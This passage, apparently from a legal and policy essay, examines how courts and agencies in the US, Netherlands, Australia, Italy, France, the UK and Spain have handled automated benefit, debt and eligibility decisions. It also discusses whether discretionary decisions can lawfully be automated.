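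Whether somebody lied is a question of fact, and the law does not let an official choose between two lawful answers. A ban on automating discretion would therefore have allowed MiDAS to decide, at least under the strict definition. The Labor Department's rule would have prevented this because it required an investigation whether or not the decision involved discretion. The rule's weakness was that the agency denied it existed until after the harm had occurred.

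#### Suing the officials and suing the state

Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants sued agency officials and contractors in federal court. In 2019 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit denied the officials qualified immunity at that early stage. On the facts alleged, the agency had ended people's benefits and seized their tax refunds without a prior hearing, and any reasonable official would have known this was unlawful. The court saw no reason to treat the case differently because a computer had triggered the decisions.

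In 2021 the district court again refused immunity to two supervisors, but the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed in 2023. By then the case against the supervisors concerned only four claimants and the wording of the agency's forms. The evidence showed that the agency had sent notices to all four, giving them 30 days to protest, and that the claimants lost money only months or years later. No earlier case had clearly established that such procedures were inadequate, so the supervisors were immune. The court did not decide whether the procedures were adequate, and it did not address automatic fraud findings.

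A separate class action in the state courts, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, was more successful. The agency had accused Grant Bauserman of fraud and taken his tax refunds, but later withdrew the accusation. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing ran from the seizure of property, not from the fraud notice, which helped people who first learned of the accusation when the state took their money. In 2022 the court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating the due process guarantee in Michigan's constitution. Qualified immunity did not block these claims because they were against the state itself. The state agreed that year to pay $20 million.

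### Dutch childcare benefits: a bound decision until October 2019

Working parents in the Netherlands can receive a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the amount after the end of the year. Until 2019, if parents could not prove that they had paid their whole share of the costs, the authority set their benefit for the year at zero. It then demanded all the money back, because under the statute they owed the amount to be recovered "in full". The Council of State, the highest general administrative court, upheld both steps for years, reading them as bound decisions.

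Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the authority advances €9,000. The parent should pay the other €1,000 but can prove paying only €700 of it. Under the old reading, the parent had to repay the full €9,000 because €300 was unproven.

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State changed its reading of both steps. Parents could now keep a benefit in proportion to the costs they had proved. In the example, the parent would keep 90% of €9,700, or €8,730, and repay €270. The wording of the statute had not changed, but repayment became a discretionary decision, because the Council also held that the authority did not have to recover the whole of a debt and had to weigh the consequences for the family.

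Software mattered mainly in choosing whom to investigate. From 2013 the tax authority used a statistical model, trained on past applications, to select cases for checking. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. Officials examined the selected files without knowing why the model had chosen them. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The all-or-nothing reading of the law, rather than the model, made a failed check ruinous for families.

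The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament uncovered much of the rest of the affair. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

A ban on automating discretion would have made little difference because officials were already deciding the cases, and they could not have waived a family's debt out of sympathy. Before October 2019, the case law required repayment in full, so a programmer who coded that rule would have been following the law.

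A series of judgments had supported the tax authority's classification of the act, so it is too simple to say that the authority misclassified it. In 2021 the Council of State acknowledged that it had kept to its strict reading for too long. An agency that sorts its decisions into bound and discretionary ones therefore relies on an interpretation that may change. If its software treats a step as bound, somebody must check that classification when the courts issue new rulings and when the results become absurd. For example, a debt of €9,000 over a missing €300 was a reason to ask whether the statute required it.

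### Tennessee's Medicaid system: ministerial decisions that were wrong

Tennessee's Medicaid programme is the clearest example of failure in a ministerial task. Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, has many categories of eligibility. Before a state ends someone's coverage, it must check whether the person qualifies under any other category. An official who knows the relevant facts has no choice about the result.

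In 2019 Tennessee's Medicaid agency, TennCare, introduced an eligibility system that Deloitte and other contractors had built for more than $400 million. People who lost coverage sued in 2020 in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, which became a class action. In August 2024 federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Crenshaw wrote that people entitled to coverage should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get it. The judge found that the system often failed to load the right data, assigned people to the wrong households and got their eligibility wrong.

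The income limit rises with the number of people in a household, so a mistake about the household can determine the result. If the software leaves two children out of a family of three, it wrongly compares the mother's pay with the limit for one person, even though it subtracts correctly.

Failing to check an eligibility category has the same effect. Some disabled adults lose a federal disability payment because they start to receive more Social Security on a parent's work record. Federal law lets them keep Medicaid by disregarding that increase. A program that tests only their total income will end their coverage even though they still qualify under that category.

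TennCare wrongly denied coverage to thousands of people, according to press reports. The claimants sought a corrected process, not damages, so the case provides no total of their losses. Some would have gone without treatment or medicine, and correcting the process later cannot fully repair that harm.

Nobody had misclassified these decisions. If someone had asked a lawyer in advance whether TennCare could automate them under a rule like Germany's, the lawyer could reasonably have said yes. But preventing the errors required testing the program against families whose correct result was known, checking that old records had transferred properly, and keeping coverage in place while someone resolved a dispute.

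### What these failures can show about error rates

These four cases are well known because they failed, so they cannot show how often automated decisions go wrong or whether officials would do better. A program that has calculated pensions correctly for twenty years rarely leads to a lawsuit or a public inquiry, and a collection of scandals will therefore make automation look worse than it is.

Automated mistakes can also be easier to prove. Robodebt applied one formula to everyone, which allowed a court to declare a whole class of debts invalid, whereas claimants would have had to challenge scattered mistakes by officials one at a time. But people who trusted an official letter and paid a false debt may never be counted, so the known cases could also understate the errors.

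The 93% figure from Michigan is the share of reviewed fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of all unemployment claims that were wrongly judged. If software examined 100,000 claims, found fraud in 1,000 and was wrong about 930 of them, its false findings would affect fewer than 1% of the claims. They would still do serious harm to 930 people, and a fraud finding by the software would be almost worthless as evidence. The overall error rate would also depend on how many frauds the software missed, which reviewers cannot learn by checking only the claims it flagged.

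Michigan's larger review comes closest to comparing the software with officials. The reversal rate was 85% for findings made by the software alone and 44% for those in which staff took part. This suggests that staff may have prevented some false findings, but the agency did not assign cases at random, and staff may have received those with clearer evidence of fraud. Staff also worked within a process that MiDAS had largely shaped, so the 44% does not measure how well officials would have done with a fresh file and time to telephone the claimant.

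In Australia, officers had reviewed about 20,000 mismatches for each of the earlier years, according to Royal Commission passages reproduced by Self Employed Australia. The new process was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three years. The Commission thought the officers had probably already dealt with most of the real overpayments in those years. If so, automated reviews would have produced a larger share of false debts than manual reviews even if both were equally careful, because a smaller share of the remaining people owed anything. A fair test would give officials and software the same randomly chosen files and compare both sets of answers with complete pay records.

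## Judgements of need and hardship replaced by a formula

Tennessee's software failed at decisions that the law had already fixed. In Arkansas, Idaho, New South Wales and the Australian aged-care system, agencies used formulas instead of human judgement to decide how much help somebody needed, or whether to take money from somebody who might be in difficulty. If automating discretion is harmful in itself, we should find evidence of that harm in these programmes.

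Deciding how many hours of care a disabled person needs is closer to applying an evaluative term, such as "need", than to choosing between lawful outcomes. Finland's rule reserves case-by-case consideration for officials, so it would cover both kinds of decision.

### Arkansas: hours of care by group

Arkansas uses Medicaid money to pay for attendants who help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses used to judge how many hours each person needed. In January 2016 the state merged two programmes into one, ARChoices, which served about 8,800 people. The federal Medicaid agency approved the merger on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with "an objective tool", according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

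The state chose a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). A nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but software used the answers to sort people into 23 groups. It checked for certain treatments and medical conditions, then for problems with memory or behaviour, and scored how much help the person needed with tasks such as eating and using the toilet. Each group had a fixed number of hours of care. If one group received 20 hours a week and the next 30, one point could leave someone with 10 fewer hours, and the nurse could not add them back.

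Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, was among those whose care the state reduced. In January 2017 seven recipients sued in a state court. They alleged that the new method had cut their own hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

The litigation also exposed coding errors. According to press accounts, a contractor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored problems caused by diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, giving hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, in most cases too few. A nurse who set the hours after meeting Ledgerwood would have been unlikely to overlook his condition.

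The state courts, however, ruled on how the department had adopted the method. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the department in November 2017. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen held that the department had not given the public proper notice of the change and barred it from using the algorithm until it properly adopted a rule, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). The following week Griffen held the department in contempt for violating that order, according to Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

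The department could not return to the nurses' judgement. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported that a federal Medicaid official wrote that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". State legislators then reviewed a rule that would allow the algorithm. Two public health committees recommended against it, but a subcommittee approved it. The newspaper's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* reported that the subcommittee's chairman, Kim Hammer, who approved the rule, conceded that RUGs was "not the system we want". Fixing the notice therefore allowed the state to keep the formula, which it replaced in 2019.

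### Idaho: a disability budget built on 733 records

Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. All of them qualified for a place in an institution but lived at home or in the community. An assessor visited, completed a form of about six pages and typed the answers into a program. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), in the case *K.W. v. Armstrong*, explains the calculation:

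budget = constant + the sum of the amounts attached to each answer

For one participant, K.C., the program started from a constant of $24,476.75. It subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which gave $30,167.94 before it processed her other answers. The state had derived these amounts by regression on past records.

Most of those records were unusable. The state began with 3,512 from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems. Some of the rest were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, or 21% of the original number. (The court put the loss at 66%, apparently counting from the records left after the first cull.)

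The state argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. A sample of that size can be adequate if the missing records resemble the remaining ones, but in Idaho they did not fully match. The state's own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented because it had changed how it kept its database. The court also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others still unknown.

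State officials estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. The state replied that the average participant spent less than the authorised budget. But some budgets can be too low even when the average is right. Suppose three people give identical answers but need care costing $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. A formula that gives each of them $30,000 is correct on average but leaves one of them $10,000 short. Perfect records would not solve this, because the difference comes from something the form does not cover.

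Idaho officials could once review a computed budget and correct it, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. That figure probably overstates the formula's errors, since people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for a review. Still, the state abolished the process and never checked how many participants were given too little.

Appeals were a poor substitute for individual judgement of need. Two managers could raise a budget only if someone's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that no law or regulation defined. They did not have to explain a refusal. At a hearing, the officer could not change the budget, and the participant could not present the scoring booklet as evidence. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them.

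The court held that the unreliable formula violated due process by arbitrarily depriving people of their benefits. It still allowed formulas, but ordered the state to plan how to improve this one and test it regularly, let participants challenge their scores, find each of them a suitable representative, and define "health and safety". The last requirement addressed human judgement, because two managers applying an unwritten standard could also decide arbitrarily. A later settlement included a written standard and clearer notices, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

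Nobody outside the agency could have found these faults while the formula was secret. Idaho at first refused to disclose it, calling the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

### New South Wales: 1.5 million orders to banks

Under New South Wales law, Revenue NSW, the state's revenue agency, "may" recover an unpaid fine through a garnishee order, which requires a bank to pay the fine from the customer's account. The agency does not tell the customer before issuing an order, although it has usually sent at least three notices about the fine. It issued 6,905 orders in 2010–11 and 1,517,748 in 2017–18, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024). Collecting one debt could take several orders.

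From January 2016 no official approved the orders. Software selected people using criteria such as the time since the fine, and excluded others, such as those known to have died. It sent the banks a file each night. Some people discovered at the supermarket checkout that they had no money left. Many complainants accepted that they owed the fine but objected that the agency had emptied their account.

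Revenue NSW dealt with much of this by adding more rules. In August 2016 it began telling banks to leave a minimum balance, initially A$447.70 and A$587.50 from April 2024. It also told staff who handled hardship applications to consider people's circumstances. Before that, they had refunded A$100. In September 2018 it added a statistical model to identify vulnerable people and exclude them from the orders. The model was trained on data from 60,000 customers whom staff had judged eligible for a refund. Revenue NSW reported that it was 96% accurate, but this measured agreement with the agency's own judgements, so if staff had been too strict, the model would be too.

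Actionable complaints to the Ombudsman about garnishee orders fell from 220 in 2014–15 to 96 in 2017–18, although the number of orders had reached 1.5 million and the final decision was still fully automated. Many people never complain, so complaints are an imperfect measure of harm, but the fall suggests that the minimum balance and the better hardship process helped.

#### Had anyone exercised the discretion?

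In March 2019, after the Ombudsman questioned whether full automation was lawful, Revenue NSW introduced human sign-off. Each day an official received one report, typically covering thousands of people, with green or red lights for the selection rules. The software had already applied the same rules to select these people, so the lights were almost always green.

The Ombudsman asked barristers led by James Emmett for advice. They concluded in 2020 that the system had been unlawful since 2016 and that the daily report had not fully solved the problem. Revenue NSW changed the report, and in 2023 obtained an opinion from the state's Solicitor General that the latest version was lawful.

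The statute allows an order only if the decision-maker is "satisfied" that enforcement is authorised. Although the two sets of lawyers reached different conclusions, both held that a person must actually reach that view. Both also thought that an official could approve orders in batches, but could not simply rubber-stamp the software's output.

The Solicitor General and Emmett disagreed about how much choice the official had. Another section provides that enforcement action "is to be taken" once certain conditions are met. The Solicitor General read this as an obligation, which would make the decision much closer to a ministerial act. Emmett came to prefer the view that the official could still decline to act, and also thought that the official had to consider seizing property or placing a charge on land instead. Both accepted that there were reasonable arguments for either reading. An agency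 that wanted to automate only ministerial acts would have needed to resolve this disagreement first.

The Ombudsman followed the Solicitor General, but noted that only a court or Parliament could settle the point. The Ombudsman found that the system was contrary to law before March 2019, when officials made no decisions in it. From then until March 2022 it was "wrong", because the report gave officials an incomplete basis for their decisions and recorded those decisions poorly. The Ombudsman made no adverse finding about the version introduced in March 2022, in which the report explains each rule and the official ticks a box to confirm having read and understood it.

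This changes little for the person whose money the bank takes, because an official can lawfully approve thousands of orders without opening anybody's file. The Ombudsman also criticised the Solicitor General's argument that Parliament could not have expected officials to weigh alternatives in a high-volume process. The volume had risen because of the software, so it was weak evidence of what Parliament had intended in 1996.

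The state government accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations, which included reading any relevant letter from the person before issuing an order.

### Australian aged care: a computed level that assessors must accept

Revenue NSW automated a choice that the law had given to an official, whereas the Australian government wrote rules for aged care that removed the choice. Its Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, funds continuing help at one of eight levels. An assessor talks to the older person and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm calculates the level.

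Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 requires assessors to accept that level even if they think it is wrong, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). They may override the tool only to recommend certain other services, such as residential care, end-of-life care or a short period of restorative care. HelloCare (2025) reported that guidance from May 2025 had allowed them to adjust results. However, The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided before its 2024–25 budget to remove that power.

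Choosing the level has therefore become close to a ministerial act, but the published law does not contain the whole calculation. The algorithm's three layers cover what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex. A departmental official wrote in October 2025 that the Rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations used for the third. Unlike a New Jersey worker calculating a weekly benefit, an older person therefore cannot work out the correct level from the Rules alone. The official added that independent experts could examine the algorithm.

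The department emphasised that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments, which came from a three-month trial in 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial and mainly considered whether the data could support a system operating alongside human funding decisions. It did not examine whether the system would be good enough to replace the human decision-maker, and it advised running such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. The trial therefore provides little support for removing the override.

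#### Pressure to restore the override

In February 2026 the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm relied on assessors' advice and did not replace it, as Egan (2026) reported in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*. This is true of the answers assessors enter, but assessors do not decide how much weight each answer gets.

In June the opposition senator Anne Ruston put forward a bill to restore the override (HelloCare, 2026). According to the campaign petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed such a bill but the government is blocking it in the lower house.

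The department instead let assessors reopen and amend assessments, which critics called a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. It is sensible to let assessors correct mistakes, but an assessor who thinks the level is too low and cannot override it now has a reason to change accurate answers until the algorithm produces a higher one. Assessors would then be exercising discretion again, but less visibly than through an override with written reasons, and the altered answers would corrupt the data the department needs to improve the tool.

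The Commonwealth Ombudsman found on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee also recommended in November that clinicians be able to override the result.

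#### Disability budgets

The government plans a similar change for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians. An algorithm would use answers from an assessment called I-CAN to determine funding. Nobody had validated it as of September 2026, according to Weisenberger's *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (2026). Weisenberger's earlier article, *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target* (2026), criticised the plan for taking people out of the process. The aged-care dispute shows that how far officials can depart from a computed budget matters more than the choice of questionnaire.

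Some NDIS budgets began to fall on 1 October 2026, according to the NDIS's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026). The algorithm was still a plan a few days earlier, so those reductions are not evidence about it.

### Consistency and its limits

| Programme | Judgement replaced | Could a person change the result? | Main faults | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, from 2016 | Hours of care a person needs | Nurses could not | Coding errors, no proper notice, large cuts | Courts required a properly adopted rule; state replaced the method in 2019 |
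| Idaho, before 2016 ruling | Cost of a person's care | On appeal, under an undefined standard | Poor data, no testing, inadequate notices and appeals | Court ordered improvements; settlement |
| New South Wales, from 2016 | Whether to take money from an account | Refund afterwards; daily sign-off from 2019 | No decision by an official, emptied accounts | Unlawful until 2019; no adverse finding from March 2022 |
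| Aged care, from November 2025 | Level of help at home | Assessors cannot; review on request | No override, part of the formula outside the Rules | Exceptional review expected in January 2027 |

The formulas made one part of these decisions more consistent. Two nurses might have given the same woman 30 and 40 hours, but a formula gives her one figure as long as the answers are the same. This consistency especially helps people who are less able to argue with an assessor. Miller (2023), the NSW Ombudsman who later found the garnishee system unlawful, accepts in *A New ‘Machinery of Government’* that automation can improve accuracy and consistency and reduce individual bias.

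But a formula cannot make the assessors' answers consistent. Idaho's assessors had to choose whether someone needed "supervision", "assistance" or "total support" to use the toilet, and each choice changed the budget. The court noted that a few points on the scoring booklet could change the budget by thousands of dollars. To measure consistency properly, an agency would have to send two assessors separately to the same people and compare the final results. A formula can also give the same wrong result every time, as it would if it always gave the woman 32 hours when she needed 40.

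### Harm from automation, data or notice

Much of the harm in Arkansas and Idaho could have happened in a purely ministerial process. Software that mishandles cerebral palsy will give wrong results whether or not the law gives officials a choice, and a person who receives no explanation cannot challenge even simple arithmetic. Robodebt similarly combined bad evidence with poor notice. A ban on automating discretion would have prevented these errors only by keeping the software out.

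Fixing the code, data and notices would not have removed all of the harm. When Arkansas properly adopted its rule, disabled people were still testifying that their hours were inadequate. The state could have reduced that harm by assigning more hours to each group, so part of the problem was a decision about spending. But no number of hours suits everyone in a group whose members have different needs, and increasing everyone's hours would be an expensive way to help the few whom the questionnaire describes badly.

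The garnishee orders are the clearest case of harm from missing judgement, because many of the people who complained did owe the money. An official who saw that an order would leave a parent unable to buy food could have waited or offered instalments. But a fixed minimum balance, which requires no judgement, could prevent the worst of these outcomes for everyone, including people who would never have asked for help. This rule works because nearly everybody needs money for food. Care needs vary much more, so a similar rule for home care is harder to write.

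It may therefore be best for these programmes to start with a formula's result and have people correct it, giving written reasons. The corrections would also show where the formula fails. If Australia's new reviewers keep raising the level for people with motor neurone disease, for example, the department will know what to fix. It would also have to reassess a random sample to find errors affecting people who never ask for a review.

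## Court rulings on automated decisions

The Arkansas and Idaho courts objected to a lack of notice, bad data and weak appeals, but they did not bar formulas from replacing human judgement. Courts in other countries have considered more directly what software may decide and what an agency must be able to explain about it, but they have rarely resolved a case by classifying the act as ministerial or discretionary.

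### Whether anyone had made a decision

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. The Commissioner of Taxation "may" waive interest if, for example, special circumstances make a waiver fair and reasonable, so granting one is a discretionary act. Pintarich's accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. In December the office sent a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, which it described as including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from a bank and paid on time. The office later said it had not yet decided whether to waive the interest, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part.

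The official handling the request, Ian Celantano, had typed some details into one of hundreds of computer templates, and the system had produced and sent the letter. He had not read it and did not know that it mentioned interest. He also wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive such a large sum.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. They read the letter as Pintarich had, but found there was no decision to enforce because nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. They accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such mix-ups were unlikely to be common.

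Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He thought an agency should not be able to disown a letter because it differed from what an official had in mind. Kerr compared Celantano to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He doubted that the problem would stay rare, since agencies increasingly combine automated and human work.

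Kerr's prediction looks sound, because an official who approves a language model's letters without reading them would be in much the same position as Celantano. But the majority's rule prevents a software error from giving away public money when no authorised person chose to do so. Kerr noted that the office could instead have argued that the waiver was a legally invalid decision. It would then have had to identify a legal error, whereas under the majority's approach it only had to show what Celantano had been thinking.

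The majority's test requires a mental process whether or not a decision involves discretion, so it could also cast doubt on fully automated ministerial acts, such as a program issuing a dog licence. Some Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's decision as the agency's own. Kerr cited one, the law on registering business names. Austria's Constitutional Court accepted in 1987 that nobody needed to form an intention about the individual decision.

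English law has not settled whether software can make decisions on a minister's behalf. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales said that a minister's power to act through civil servants does not necessarily extend to software, and that courts will have to determine whether a system's output is a "decision" within the meaning of the statute (Sales, 2025).

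In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had scored a woman whose loan application then failed. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender drew strongly on it. The same article applies to public authorities, so an agency cannot assume that a machine's score falls outside the rule because an official signs the final decision.

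### Italian teachers and the limit at discretion

In 2015, Italy began hiring tens of thousands of teachers and used software to assign them to schools. Some teachers ended up far from home or at a school level they had not requested, while lower-ranked colleagues received the posts they had wanted.

A teacher can lose a preferred post to someone ranked lower because of the order in which a program fills posts, even if the program has no bug. Suppose a highly ranked teacher lists Bari first and Milan second. If the program fills the Milan posts first, it might send that teacher to Milan and later give Bari to someone ranked lower. This would not happen if the program placed teachers in order of rank. Unless the ministry explains the order, the teacher cannot tell whether the program broke the rules.

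In 2018, a first-instance administrative court in Rome ruled for teachers and rejected the ministry's reliance on software. Nicotra and Varone (2019) quote the court's objection to handing the procedure to an impersonal mechanism that could not assess individual cases. The court wanted officials to assess each case, however many teachers were involved.

In *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019), Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, approved of automation for standardised procedures that process many applications, rely on verifiable data and involve no discretionary assessment. The software itself could not exercise discretion. Officials had to exercise any discretion when they designed the program, which had to contain a definite answer for every possible case. The teachers who brought the case still won because the ministry could not show how the program had assigned the posts.

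Judgment 8472 of December 2019 was the first to extend automation beyond bound decisions, though commentators disagree about which judgment did so. The court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to bound activity. It also questioned whether the distinction between bound and discretionary activity was still useful, since every official act involves some checking of facts and purposes. Judgment 881 of February 2020 repeated this reasoning. Carloni, in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, similarly treats discretion as a limit in the early case law and places the later principles in a second phase.

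Some of the confusion comes from judgment 2270, which did allow discretion in designing the program, the "anticipation" that Ferrari Zumbini describes.

Judgment 8472 generally encouraged agencies to use software, AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo* reports, but subject to three principles:

1. People must be able to find out that an algorithm is being used and understand how it works.
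2. The algorithm must not be the only basis for the decision, so a person must be able to check it and confirm or reject the result.
3. The algorithm must not discriminate.

Under the second principle, judgment 8472 did not allow software to exercise discretion alone. The court replaced a limit based on the type of decision with a requirement for human involvement. Italy's 2025 law on AI takes the same approach. The court had changed its view of discretion within eight months, but the ministry still lost, again because it could not explain the results.

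### Self-learning systems in France

In 2018 French senators challenged a bill that let public authorities make individual decisions solely by algorithm. They argued that authorities would give up their power to assess individual cases, and that nobody could know in advance which rules a self-learning system would apply.

The Constitutional Council upheld the provision in decision 2018-765 DC. It noted that the algorithm would apply rules and criteria that the authority had set in advance, and it relied on several safeguards. The authority must state in each decision that it was made by algorithm, and must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot explain them without revealing protected secrets, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The person affected can appeal, and the authority may not decide the appeal solely by algorithm. The authority also may not base a decision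 solely on an algorithm that processes sensitive data, such as health records.

The Council added that the authority must control the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This does not ban every system built by machine learning, since an authority could train a model, test it, approve it and then keep it unchanged. A language model with fixed weights does not change between claims, so it could arguably pass this part of the test. The duty to explain is harder to meet, because the model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached the result.

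### Correct calculations under an irrational rule

Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, depends on the wages received in each monthly assessment period. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), four single mothers challenged how the benefit was calculated when their employers paid them early because their usual payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday.

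For example, suppose an employee is paid on the last day of each month, which is also the day each assessment period starts. In 2020 the employee would have been paid on Friday 31 January and again on 28 February, because 29 February was a Saturday. Both wages would have fallen in the same assessment period, and the next period, from 29 February to 30 March, would have had none.

The table assumes a monthly wage of £900 and a maximum benefit of £1,200. To keep the sums simple, it also assumes the employee can earn £200 before the benefit starts to fall. Above that, the benefit falls by 63p for each extra pound, which was the rate at the time.

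| Wages in the period | Earnings counted | Reduction | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | £900 | 63% of £700 = £441 | £759 |
| Two | £1,800 | 63% of £1,600 = £1,008 | £192 |
| None | £0 | £0 | £1,200 |

An employee would receive £1,518 in benefit over two ordinary periods, but £1,392 for the same earnings if both wages fell in the first period. The £126 difference is 63% of the £200 allowance, which goes unused in the period without wages. The employee would also receive only £192 in benefit for one period and might fall behind with the rent.

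A lower court had held that the department was misreading its regulations. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the software calculated the benefit as the regulations required. But it ruled that the minister had acted irrationally by not making an exception for this group. The problem was predictable and arbitrary, and the women could not avoid it by budgeting carefully. The department had argued for a simple rule that its computers could apply without staff. It later changed the regulations so that it could move one of the two wages to another period.

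Calculating the award was a ministerial act, whether an official or a program did it, because the regulations fixed the amount. The unlawful choice was the minister's earlier decision about what the regulations should contain. A more accurate calculator, or an official without the power to make an exception, would have produced the same unfair result.

A year later, the same court showed how limited the *Johnson* ruling was. Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week, which was enough in principle to exempt her from a cap on her benefits. But the test compared her wages in each calendar month with 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, and her employer paid her every four weeks. Each payment covered 64 hours, while the test required about 69 hours' pay in an average month, so she fell short in 11 months out of 12. The Court of Appeal upheld the rule in 2021, reversing a judge who had found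 it irrational. Courts will therefore sometimes accept a crude result from a simple automated rule, and it is hard to predict when they will intervene.

### Access to the code

In Spain, electricity suppliers use a government program called BOSCO to check whether customers qualify for the *bono social*, a discount for low-income and other vulnerable customers. The supplier enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO reports that the applicant qualifies, does not qualify, or could not be checked. The legal conditions are almost entirely fixed, so this is close to a pure bound decision.

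Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, reported that BOSCO was wrongly refusing some widows and asking large families for consent that the law did not require. Civio requested the source code to look for more errors. In 2019 Spain's transparency council granted access to technical documents and test results but not the code, and two courts upheld the refusal.

The government argued before the Tribunal Supremo, Spain's supreme court, that BOSCO was only a tool. It said the conditions were already public, so a rejected applicant could prove that they met them without knowing how the program worked. It also cited its copyright in the software and the risk of hackers using the code to reach sensitive data, such as records of disability or domestic violence.

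Civio won in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). The court reasoned that when an administration automates a decision, the reasons for the decision are in the parameters written into the code, so a description of what the program is meant to do is not enough to check whether it follows the law. BOSCO did not tell rejected applicants which condition they had failed, and because it was automatic, any error would be repeated across cases.

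The court gave the copyright argument little weight because the state had written the program to perform a public duty, not to sell it. On security, it accepted expert evidence that disclosing code makes any program's weaknesses more serious. But if that general risk justified refusal, nobody could obtain a public body's code. Outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses before an attacker exploits them, and Spain had itself published the code of its COVID-19 tracing app. The court suggested that an authority could limit copying by requiring the recipient to sign an undertaking on how they would use the code.

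The Tribunal Supremo held that transparency may "sometimes" require access to code, and relied heavily on BOSCO's role in deciding social rights. The judgment did not overturn any individual refusal or open every public program to inspection. In 2017, a Rome court had similarly given a teachers' union the source code of the program used for transfers.

Disclosure is most useful for ministerial acts, where an expert can prove an error by comparing the code with the law. It would help less with a language model, because its weights are a vast set of numbers that would reveal little to Civio's experts. They would learn more from the agency's instructions to the model, the exact version the agency used, and the model's results on test files. They would also need to run the model themselves, because this information would not show every mistake.

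An Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. The company might, for example, explain what difference in her data would have changed the result.

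### Fettering discretion

An agency fetters its discretion if it applies a fixed rule where the law requires it to judge each case on its merits. In the leading English case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the Board of Trade had refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but each cost only about £20. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because an authority may have a rule as long as it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

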